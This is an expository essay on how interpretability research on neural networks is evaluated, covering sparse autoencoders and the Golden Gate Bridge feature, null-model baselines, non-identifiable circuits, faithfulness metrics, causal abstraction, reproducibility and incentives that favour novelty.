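# How interpretability research should be judged: novelty, generalisation, reproducibility, and explaining versus steering

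## What does interpretability research produce, and why is it hard to judge?

Interpretability research explains why a neural network behaves as it does, mainly by studying what happens inside it. A neural network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable values. Its developers design the training process that sets these values, but do not write the values themselves. In their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note that developers almost never understand the mechanisms behind what their systems can do. They also set a demanding standard for understanding, which is to know the mechanisms well enough to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

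Researchers disagree about how to tell good interpretability research from bad. Potts (2025), an interpretability researcher, writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that he and his colleagues are used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. An example makes the disagreement easier to follow. In May 2024, the AI company Anthropic reported that it had found something inside its language model Claude 3 Sonnet that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers found it and what happened when they amplified it.

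### Neurons, features, probes and circuits

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, with one activation per token. The simplest result an interpretability researcher can produce is a description of a neuron. The researcher collects the texts on which the neuron is most active, looks for what they share, and writes a label.

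But many neurons have no single label. Sharkey and colleagues recount how researchers kept finding neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Templeton and colleagues saw the same when they inspected 50 randomly chosen neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. One explanation is that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many activations. On this account, a network can fit in more directions than it has activations because the directions overlap slightly. Researchers call a concept that a network represents internally a "feature".

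To find features, Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few active features out of a very large stock. For a list of activations x, the SAE produces

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

where b is a fixed offset, each d is one feature's direction, and each f(x) is a number, zero or above, for how active that feature is on the current token. Training pushes down the sum of two quantities. One is the squared difference between the original activations and the rewritten ones, which keeps the rewriting accurate. The other is a penalty, λ·Σ fᵢ(x)·‖dᵢ‖, which grows with the total amount of feature activity and so keeps most features at zero. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for.

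The largest of Anthropic's three SAEs had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token, and its reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of its features were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The strongest activations of feature 31,164,353 were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

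A probe instead starts with a concept the researcher already has in mind, such as the bridge. The researcher collects texts that mention the bridge and texts that do not, then trains a small classifier to tell the two apart from the activations alone. This takes a new dataset for every concept, and it can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for. It also detects a correlation, so a successful probe shows that information about the bridge is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

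A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that together carry out one task. To take an invented example, a circuit might run from parts that detect the words "Golden" and "Gate", through the bridge feature, to parts that make "San Francisco" more likely to come next. Steering vectors are directions that a researcher adds to the activations to change what the model does.

### Reading, ablating, patching and steering

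Nearly all of this work rests on four operations.

To read an activation, a researcher runs the model on a text and records the numbers at a chosen layer. The SAE then turns those numbers into a single value per token for the bridge feature. Reading doesn't change the model, so it can only establish correlations.

To ablate a part, the researcher removes or neutralises it and looks for a change in the output. For example, a researcher could hold the bridge feature at zero while the model answers a question about San Francisco's most famous landmark. If the answer gets worse, the model was relying on the feature. If nothing changes, either the model wasn't using the feature for that answer or another part compensated for its loss.

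Activation patching needs two runs of the model, say one on a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge and one on a matching sentence about the Brooklyn Bridge. The researcher copies an activation from the first run into the same place in the second. If the model then names San Francisco instead of New York, that activation carried the information that decided the answer.

A researcher steers a model by changing its activations as it runs, either by adding a steering vector or by holding a feature at a chosen value, which Templeton and colleagues call clamping.

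### One feature, two claims

Templeton and colleagues separately tested two claims about the bridge feature. The explanatory claim is that the feature stands for the bridge, and the steering claim is that amplifying it makes the model talk about the bridge.

To test the explanatory claim, they drew roughly 1,000 activations of the feature from the SAE's training data and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score each one from 0 (the description has nothing to do with the text) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations scored high, while weaker ones tended to occur on text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments.

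How much the drift matters is disputed. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's own scoring rates the median text that activates the feature at all as "irrelevant" to the bridge. The critique compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". One commenter replies that activation strength does matter, because removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones, but grants that the weak ones also have some effect. Templeton and colleagues likewise emphasise the largest activations, which affect behaviour most. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the label suggests, namely that when this feature is strongly active, the text is about the bridge.

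Templeton and colleagues had trouble rigorously measuring the converse, whether the feature is active every time the bridge comes up. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in each of them.

To test the steering claim, the researchers clamped the feature to ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic let the public try a steered version, *Golden Gate Claude*, for 24 hours as a research demonstration. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that can't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The researchers produced this behavior by changing the model's internal activations, without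 retraining it or instructing it to play a bridge.

Neither test can replace the other. A feature could track the bridge accurately while nothing later in the network depended on it, just as a car's fuel gauge tracks the fuel but moving the needle by hand adds none to the tank. Setting the feature to ten times its highest observed value also puts the model in a state it does not reach on ordinary text, so the resulting replies are poor evidence of what the feature does at normal strength.

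Templeton and colleagues are explicit about this with a different feature, which is active on bugs in code, such as misspelled variable names and division by zero. After showing this, they ask whether the feature also controls behaviour, and say that they need different experiments to find out. When they clamped the feature to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that was not there. When they clamped it to a negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output that the code would have given without the bug.

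A side experiment in the same paper suggests that a direction can steer a model even when researchers can't interpret it. For a few concepts, the team built simple directions by subtracting the activations on negative examples from those on positive ones. They couldn't make sense of any of these directions from the texts that activated them most. Steering with most of the directions also failed, but a few changed the model's behaviour as intended.

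### Why the results are hard to judge

Interpretability research is hard to judge, most obviously because researchers have no correct answers to check their results against. When an image classifier labels a cat as a dog, a researcher can count the error. No list exists of the concepts that Claude 3 Sonnet really uses, so researchers cannot check an SAE's 34 million candidate concepts in the same way. Templeton and colleagues discuss this under the heading "Inability to Evaluate". They can optimise a mix of accuracy and sparsity, but this is only a proxy for what they want, and they do not know how they would recognise a good trade-off between the two. When they tried a different sparsity penalty, the proxy scores improved but the features became less interpretable, for reasons they could not identify.

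Without known correct answers to check against, readers judge an explanation by whether it sounds right. That is a weak guide to its faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the model computes. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warned that anyone who tunes explanations to satisfy people may end up with "misleading but plausible" ones. As a human precedent, he cited institutions that credited their admissions decisions to virtues such as leadership or originality, an explanation that often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Automatic labelling has the same problem. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), reports that it can assign plausible explanations even in random settings, which is the reason for comparing findings with null models, cases where there is nothing to find.

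The field also lacks a shared standard for comparing methods. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, contrast it with mainstream machine learning, where a new method has to beat earlier ones on established benchmarks, and where those benchmarks have moved from toy problems to realistic tasks. They call this a "forcing function" and say that interpretability has none. They propose judging work by its actionability, the extent to which it supports decisions outside interpretability research. AxBench, which compares methods of steering language models, and MIB, which compares methods of locating circuits and causal variables, both date from 2025, and neither has become a standard test for new methods.

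### The first proposals for criteria

These complaints are older than the methods described above. When Lipton wrote, the debate was mostly about models that sort, score or predict, such as those used in medicine and credit, and many papers simply declared their models interpretable. He found that "interpretable" had no agreed meaning. Some authors meant transparency, which could mean that a person can step through the whole calculation, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure has known properties. Others meant post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a decision without revealing how the model reached it. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a linear model with thousands of heavily engineered inputs has a well-understood training procedure but is too complex for a person to step through. Lipton asked only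 that anyone who claims interpretability fix a definition and show evidence for it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, went on to ask what the evidence should look like. Much of the evaluation they saw came down to "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three kinds:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task, for example doctors who diagnose patients with the explanation in front of them.
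- Human-grounded evaluation uses ordinary people and a simplified task. Participants might see an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people, only a formal proxy such as sparsity. They recommend it mainly for kinds of model that human experiments have already validated, or for methods that are not yet mature.

By this scheme, most of the evidence for the bridge feature is functionally grounded. Reconstruction error and sparsity are formal proxies, and so are the scores from Claude 3 Opus, since a language model took the place of human judges (the team checked a number of its ratings by hand). No doctor, engineer or auditor did a job better because of the feature, and Templeton and colleagues write that their work does not show any feature to be useful for safety. That is consistent with Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that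 the evaluation should match the claimed contribution. Claims about what a feature represents, how it affects behaviour and whether it helps someone each need different evidence.

### Reproduction, replication and generalisation

Whatever the claim, other people will want to know whether it holds up when checked again, but disciplines use different terms for this. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reports that some use "reproducibility" for what others call "replicability". It defines reproducibility as recomputing a result from the same data and code, replicability as reaching consistent results in a new study with its own data, and generalisability as results holding in other contexts or populations. These definitions need some adjusting for interpretability, where the object of study is a trained model that anyone with access can run again.

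Reproducing a result means getting it again by re-running the same method on the same model and data, even if the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a computation, is different. To reproduce the bridge feature, researchers would retrain the SAE on the same activations from Claude 3 Sonnet and check whether a bridge feature appears. It might not, because SAEs that differ only in their seed can learn substantially different features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* therefore measures a feature's stability as the probability that a closely matching direction reappears in an independently trained SAE. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), an automated checker repeated a study of a circuit that predicts several tokens in a row and got a score of 0.72 in all three runs, while the original study reported 0.66. The new score was better, but the difference is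 still a problem if the same procedure was supposed to give the same answer. Even an exact match doesn't prove a result right, because re-running code with a bug repeats the error.

Replication means testing the same claim about the same model again, with independent code or a new experiment. Another team might write its own SAE code, draw a new sample of the same kind of text and look for the bridge feature. The LessWrong critique tried something similar using published feature lists. It took 22 safety-relevant features listed for Anthropic's smallest SAE, looked for counterparts in the list for the largest SAE, which was trained on the same model, and found 7. A commenter objected that the lists were not exhaustive and estimated an 80% chance of finding more matches with full access, so the count is weak evidence of instability.

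A finding generalises if it holds for inputs, tasks or models other than those studied. Testing it on more English web text is replication, because the kind of input is the same. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text and found that the bridge feature was also active on images of the bridge, so the finding generalised to a new kind of input. Repeating the experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet can't show whether it also generalises across models, which requires looking for a bridge feature in a different model.

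## What must an explanation beat before it counts as a finding?

A result can reproduce on every run and still come from the method instead of the network. Automatic labelling, for example, can produce plausible descriptions even in random settings. So before anyone asks whether an explanation is new or useful, it must be more convincing than what the same method produces where there is nothing to explain. Researchers usually check this by running the method on a null model, most often a network with the same architecture but random weights.

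The check became well known through work on image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the maps from before and after. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map of how the network recognises birds ought to change completely. Some maps hardly changed, so they must have depended mostly on the picture and the architecture, which were all that stayed the same.

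### Random networks also yield good descriptions

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the check to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the activations of five versions:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it stood before any training
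- a model with every weight redrawn at random, matching the mean and variance of the trained weights
- the same, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token
- a control, which was the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word had a different representation every time it occurred

The test used 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters read texts on which a feature was active and wrote a description of the feature. It was then given passages with some tokens marked and used its description to judge whether those tokens activate the feature. The score is the probability that a correctly marked passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

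On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The usual measures of reconstruction accuracy showed broadly the same pattern. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, so the score is least informative for the larger models that researchers most want to understand. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text made little difference. The description score also didn't reliably identify a bad SAE. Heap and colleagues trained a deliberately crude SAE on the 1-billion-parameter model, allowing it to use only four features at a time. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard SAE, yet its descriptions scored about the same.

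Suppose, for illustration, that descriptions score 0.80 on average for a trained network and 0.78 for an untrained, random one, while guessing scores 0.50. The trained network beats guessing by 0.30, but the random network beats it by 0.28, so only the remaining 0.02 is evidence of learned structure.

A random network can have features worth describing, probably in part because text has structure of its own. Any given word is rare, and as long as it has a consistent embedding, even random layers will turn it into a characteristic pattern of activations. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, one feature's strongest activations were all on the word "trainers" and another's on "papers". A description that mentions the word is therefore correct. Heap and colleagues grant that an SAE might be faithfully interpreting the simple computation that a random network performs. Their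 experiments with artificial data suggest that random layers preserve sparse structure in the input and may even add to it, but do not establish which effect matters more in language models.

This also points to the best reply on behalf of SAEs, which is that some features of trained networks are real even where an average score can't show it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

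H = −Σ p(t)·log p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token t. A feature that is active only on "trainers" has an entropy of zero. In the trained models entropy rose in later layers, while in the randomised ones it tended to stay low. They then plotted entropy against description score for individual features of the largest model. In the randomised versions, the more widely a feature's activity spread, the worse its description did. In the control, features spread widely and had poor descriptions. Only the trained model had features that were both spread over many tokens and well explained.

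So the result is evidence against relying on the average score, and it leaves open how many SAE features are real. Heap and colleagues admit that entropy is only a rough measure of how abstract a feature is, but it separated trained networks from random ones when the standard score could not. Evidence about a single feature can also distinguish the two. For example, one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and images of it, and a network with random weights has no obvious way to connect them. The null model also isn't always hard to beat. In earlier work on chess, which Heap and colleagues cite, SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

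### How large a gap is large enough?

A gap of 0.02 could also be luck, because one random network will score a little higher than another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, proposes using statistics to settle such questions. Its title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made.

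The paper's proposal is to treat an explanation as an estimate, something a researcher infers from limited data and should report with its uncertainty. The simplest test runs the whole method on the trained network to get a score, then repeats it on B random networks. The p-value, which is how often chance alone would do this well, is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

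If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Suppose that in the invented example the 100 random networks average 0.78 and 12 of them reach the trained network's 0.80. Then p is 13/101, or about 0.13, and most researchers would not call the gap a finding.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes. The first experiment used probes on BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomly re-initialised copies of BERT, although the later layers did show an upward trend. In the second experiment, the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and only those on BERT's middle layers beat probes on the random copies.

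The third experiment had a more positive result. It tested whether a Pythia model with 160 million parameters represents where places are, by training probes to predict latitude and longitude from place names. The random copies kept the trained embeddings and had random weights everywhere else. The accuracy measure was R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average location. The embeddings alone reached about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38, while the trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. Without the null model, a researcher might have credited all of the trained model's accuracy to its layers, when most of it was already present in the embeddings.

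A layer can fail the test and still contain the information, because the test measures only what the trained network adds. Many words are almost always the same part of speech, so a probe can learn a good deal from the word's identity, which survives a pass through random layers. What counts as "adding" depends on the null model. Comparing against a fully random network tests whether training made any difference. Comparing against one that keeps its trained embeddings tests whether the later layers contributed anything, and shuffling the labels tests whether the probe is just fitting noise. A paper that reports beating "a random baseline" therefore needs to specify which one.

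*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that testing against a null need not take much compute, since several kinds of null require a single run of the model or less. That holds for a probe, but an SAE takes more compute because researchers have to train a new one for every random network. Heap and colleagues repeated their experiments with five random seeds only on their smallest model. *The Dead Salmons* also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to come up with hypotheses. This seems right, as long as nobody later cites the exploratory result as if it had passed the test.

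### Many explanations can fit one network

Beating a random network shows that there is something to explain, but several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can single out one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that looks for algorithms inside networks, are identifiable. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively.

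One network that Méloux and colleagues studied had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". To find out which parts of this network computed XOR, they tested every possible circuit by removing all the other neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that computed it perfectly.

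They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron, and kept every assignment that was consistent with the activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, and there were about 45,500 across all the circuits. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

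As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the interpretations down to one either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

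It is unsettled whether this matters for language models. These were toy networks on toy tasks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models might behave differently, though they want anyone who believes so to show why. They did find 3,209 valid circuits in just the final layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. A pragmatic response is that several explanations can coexist as long as each one predicts and controls the network's behaviour. That is reasonable if a researcher only wants prediction, but less satisfactory for an engineer who has to repair a fault, because two circuits that predict the same outputs can suggest changing different neurons.

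### What a faithfulness score measures

Researchers can't try every circuit in a language model, so they propose one and measure its faithfulness. They ablate everything outside the circuit and compare the output with the full model's. In a hypothetical example, if the full model favours the correct answer by 4.0 points and the circuit alone favours it by 3.6, the circuit recovers 90% of the behaviour.

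There is more than one way to ablate an activation. Zero ablation sets it to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of similar inputs, which removes what is specific to this input but keeps what the inputs share. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to small changes in the ablation method, and illustrates the difference with a much-studied task called indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence such as "When Anna and Ben left the shop, Ben gave the keys to" and should continue with "Anna".

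To do this, the model has to predict both that a name comes next and which name it is. Every sentence in the test set calls for a name, so under mean ablation the signal for "a name comes next" can survive in the averages, and the circuit only has to choose between Anna and Ben. Zero ablation removes that signal unless the circuit includes the parts that produce it. The same circuit could therefore recover 90% of the behaviour under mean ablation and 30% under zero ablation (again, invented numbers), and both scores could be correct because they measure performance on different tasks.

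Researchers often grade automatic circuit-finding methods by how closely their output matches a published circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* warns that this can mislead if the published circuit came from a different kind of ablation, since the automatic method may have correctly solved a different problem. The paper recommends that researchers describe their procedure precisely and decide which task they expect the circuit to perform.

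Several different explanations can all get a perfect faithfulness score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If either part is ablated to zero, the other still produces the right output. So "the circuit is A", "the circuit is B" and "the circuit is both" all get perfect scores. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a choice between A and B, which are interchangeable.

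A different experiment distinguishes the explanations. If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but someone who believed B was the whole circuit would have predicted 0. The equivalent experiment on B rules out A as the whole circuit, which leaves only the explanation that includes both. Choosing these experiments is easy because there are only two parts. In a large network, where backup pathways may operate only in certain contexts, nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish the candidate explanations.

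### A flexible enough translation fits any algorithm

Causal abstraction provides more demanding evidence by comparing a network with a proposed algorithm step by step. The researcher runs the algorithm on one input but replaces the value of an intermediate step with its value from another input. They then make the corresponding change in the network by activation patching. If the network implements the algorithm, both should give the same output. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which they do.

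To do this, the researcher needs a way to translate between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Most papers assume that the translation is linear, so that each variable corresponds to one or more directions. The theory of causal abstraction doesn't require that, and there is growing evidence that networks encode some information in other ways. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the translation can be non-linear, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs produce different activations. Roughly speaking, if the activations still distinguish every input, a sufficiently powerful translation can compute the algorithm's variables itself, even if the network never did.

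Experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this. With a powerful enough translation, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on indirect object identification. The smallest trained Pythia models also matched the algorithm, although they can't do the task. Other researchers had earlier studied a simpler task about whether pairs of items are equal, and found the first layer easiest to match to the algorithm. When Sutter and colleagues repeated that experiment with more powerful translations, the pattern disappeared.

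Allowing only linear translations avoids the problem, as Sutter and colleagues agree, but the result then depends on an assumption about how the network stores information. If the true encoding isn't linear, a linear search may miss an algorithm that is really there. Nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, which Sutter and colleagues call the dilemma. One of their results suggests a partial solution. As training progressed, the translation needed for a perfect match became simpler. A researcher could therefore report the simplest translation that works for the trained network and the simplest that works for a random copy, and treat the difference in complexity as the evidence.

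### Networks with known answers

Researchers can also test whether a method finds something they know is there. Following earlier work, Heap and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. They generated data from 512 known features, compressed it into lists of 256 numbers, and checked how closely the directions an SAE learned matched the original features. The SAE recovered the features almost perfectly, but only when it had enough features and the sparsity penalty was in a middle range. Researchers can't make the same comparison on a real language model, because it has no known original features to compare against.

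The same idea works for circuits. A researcher writes a short program, converts it into the weights of a network, and runs a circuit-finding method on that network. The program shows which parts belong in the circuit, so both missing and superfluous parts count as errors. This also avoids grading the method against a published circuit that might be wrong. Such networks tend to be smaller and tidier than trained language models, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on a language model. Failure on them is still a strong reason to distrust the method elsewhere.

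Benchmarks on ordinary trained models make up for some of this. *MIB* (Mueller et al., 2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared methods on the same models and tasks. At finding the variables of a proposed algorithm, SAE features did no better than plain neurons, even though an SAE takes far more compute than reading the neurons directly. A method that learns from examples of the variable did best. But *MIB* mostly can't check answers against a known truth. It relies on faithfulness and interventions, so its scores still depend on the choice of ablation, although that choice is the same for every method.

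### Standards for the claims themselves

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want interpretability to help evaluate AI models, alongside tests of what the models can do. For that, they argue, its claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. Reproducibility, for them, includes holding up on unfamiliar inputs as well as across repeated runs. A predictive claim forecasts how the model will behave in untested conditions.

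Their running example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and must choose the doctor's gender. Suppose that one neuron causes the model to choose the masculine form, and that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the model is inferring gender from a profession, or it might respond to men, in which case it isn't. Both explanations fit the training data, but they make different predictions about sentences with a female doctor or a man who isn't a doctor, so those are the sentences worth testing.

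Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against these demands, and none meets all three:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models have to predict concepts chosen by experts, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and base their final answer on those concepts. "Attention" here means treating the weights a model gives to different tokens as an explanation of its output. SAEs fail on reproducibility partly because their features depend on their training data and, as other work shows, on the random seed.

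These ratings are judgments about whole families of methods, and a careful study could deserve a better rating than its family. The "yes" for probing also needs a caveat, because probes for positive film reviews worked about as well on randomised copies of BERT as on BERT itself. A probe can therefore give reproducible results without revealing anything the network learned. Requiring falsifiability can address this, but only if researchers state in advance that an equally high score on a random network would count against their explanation.

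A related problem is which results get published. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the vast majority of studies in its field use a single interpretation method and report only isolated successes. It reports tests of several methods on models that predict where transcription factors, proteins that control genes, attach to DNA. The methods often gave contradictory explanations for identical predictions. They could also miss known regulatory motifs, the short DNA patterns that these proteins recognise, and fail to reflect how the model had made its prediction.

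Genomics has an advantage here because biologists already know some of the motifs and can use them as a partial answer key. When a method misses a motif, the method may be at fault, or the model may have made its prediction without that motif. The paper therefore argues that researchers should assess biological validity and faithfulness separately, along with consistency between methods. It recommends following the example of clinical trials, where researchers have to report adverse events as well as successes. The equivalent for an SAE would be to publish a random sample of features, including those with poor descriptions, alongside the striking examples. Heap and colleagues do something similar by printing randomly drawn features from their trained and randomised networks, and some of the descriptions are so vague that they could apply to almost any text.

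## How much should novelty count?

An explanation can pass every test against chance and still be something researchers already knew. Whether that counts against it depends on what its authors claim is new. They may claim a new method, a new finding about models, a new interpretation of others' findings, or a new use, and each claim needs different evidence.

Researchers should compare a new method with existing methods, including simple ones, on the same task. The novelty of a sparsity penalty, for example, is not a reason to adopt it. When Templeton and colleagues tried a different penalty on Claude 3 Sonnet, the features became harder to interpret.

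A new finding needs evidence that it is true of the model and did not come from the method or from a few lucky examples. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field, gives the example of induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2022. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Given the text "ABABA", certain heads work together to find the token that came after an earlier "A", so that the model can predict "B". To support such a claim, a researcher could use existing tools to disable the heads and check that the model gets worse at continuing repeated text, and then to look for similar heads in other models.

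A new interpretation needs to predict something that the old one doesn't. Researchers knew that many neurons respond to several unrelated things before anyone proposed that networks represent concepts as overlapping directions. Describing the same neurons in terms of directions adds no support for the proposal. A better test is to give a small network more neurons. With more room, its concepts should overlap less, so fewer neurons should respond to several unrelated things.

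A paper that proposes a new use should give evidence that it meets a real need, but its method can be ordinary. NeurIPS (2026), one of the main machine learning conferences, gives the example of a paper on estimating the height of forest canopies. Its core models were not new, but its authors analysed what makes the problem special and adapted the training objective to it.

### Methods before objectives

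A common complaint is that publication rewards researchers more for proposing new methods than for testing existing ones. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) develop this complaint in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, arguing that the field built its methods before deciding what they were for and how to tell whether they worked. For example, anyone who trains an SAE has to choose how sparse its features should be, but there is no agreed definition of a concept to guide that choice. Two teams can choose different settings and report different features without either being wrong, so their results are hard to combine.

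To see how common this is, they collected 617 papers on explainability or interpretability from three leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper's claims. In 77% of the papers, the main contribution was a new method. Only 11% contained a formal definition of their goal, and 11% included a study with human users. The team checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

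These figures describe what conferences publish, which isn't quite the same as what they reward. The survey has no data on rejected papers and no comparison with the rest of machine learning, where new methods may be just as common. In a blog post about the paper, Srinivas (2026) recalls that he and several co-authors ran a workshop on applications in 2023 and received surprisingly few papers about applications. So reviewers may not be the only cause, although researchers may have had few such papers to submit because the main conferences gave them little reason to do that work. The sample also extends beyond the kind of work the paper criticises. About half of the papers claimed to study models that are interpretable by design, which Moshkovitz and colleagues distinguish from the after-the-fact explanations they criticise.

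Their second survey is better evidence that researchers have produced methods faster than they have tested them. They asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and the answers covered 40 methods. About 53% had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29% cited rigorous research behind it. About 44% didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Most said the method had helped them, but the group was small, and people who find explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

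One reply is that deep learning grew the same way, with theory arriving after the architectures that worked. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that progress in deep learning was clear because predictions became measurably more accurate. Explanation has no equivalent measure, as Orgad and colleagues also complain. This is a good answer when a method's authors promise to help users. It has less force against research into how networks work, where a finding can be right or wrong before anyone has defined "explanation". Moshkovitz and colleagues say that such research is not their main target.

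They suggest that authors check five things:

- whether the paper precisely defines its goal, including who the explanation is for and how they will use it
- whether some experiment could refute the main claim
- whether the authors tested faithfulness in a way that suits the goal, and did not rely on a visualisation
- whether the explanation has a concrete real-world application
- whether people have tried it in the setting it is meant for

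The list doesn't include novelty. Srinivas adds that a paper can lack some of these elements without being bad, and that his own papers don't have them all. He makes a possible exception for the second point, and advises authors to consider removing claims that nobody could easily refute. That exception suits research on model internals, because researchers can state what result would prove them wrong even if their work has no users yet.

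### Old results under new names

Another complaint is that much of what researchers present as new isn't new. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the problem to a historical accident. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image classifiers, to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps. In that field the approach was new. In 2021 this line of work turned to language models, where researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been publishing work on probes, studies of single neurons and experiments that intervened on a model's internals since at least 2016. The newcomers mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers until 2023, so many NLP researchers didn't know about it either.

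Much of the evidence for the clash that followed comes from social media, where NLP researchers called particular results "not new". These posts show that the researchers were frustrated, but not that they were right. The technical examples are stronger evidence. For instance, a popular guide to the field credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

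Misplaced credit is unfair, but repeating old mistakes does more damage to the research. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, and they then developed better controls. Heap and colleagues showed only in 2025 that the usual description scores for SAEs could be about as high for random networks as for trained ones. Anyone who knew the probing literature would have had good reason to make that comparison from the start.

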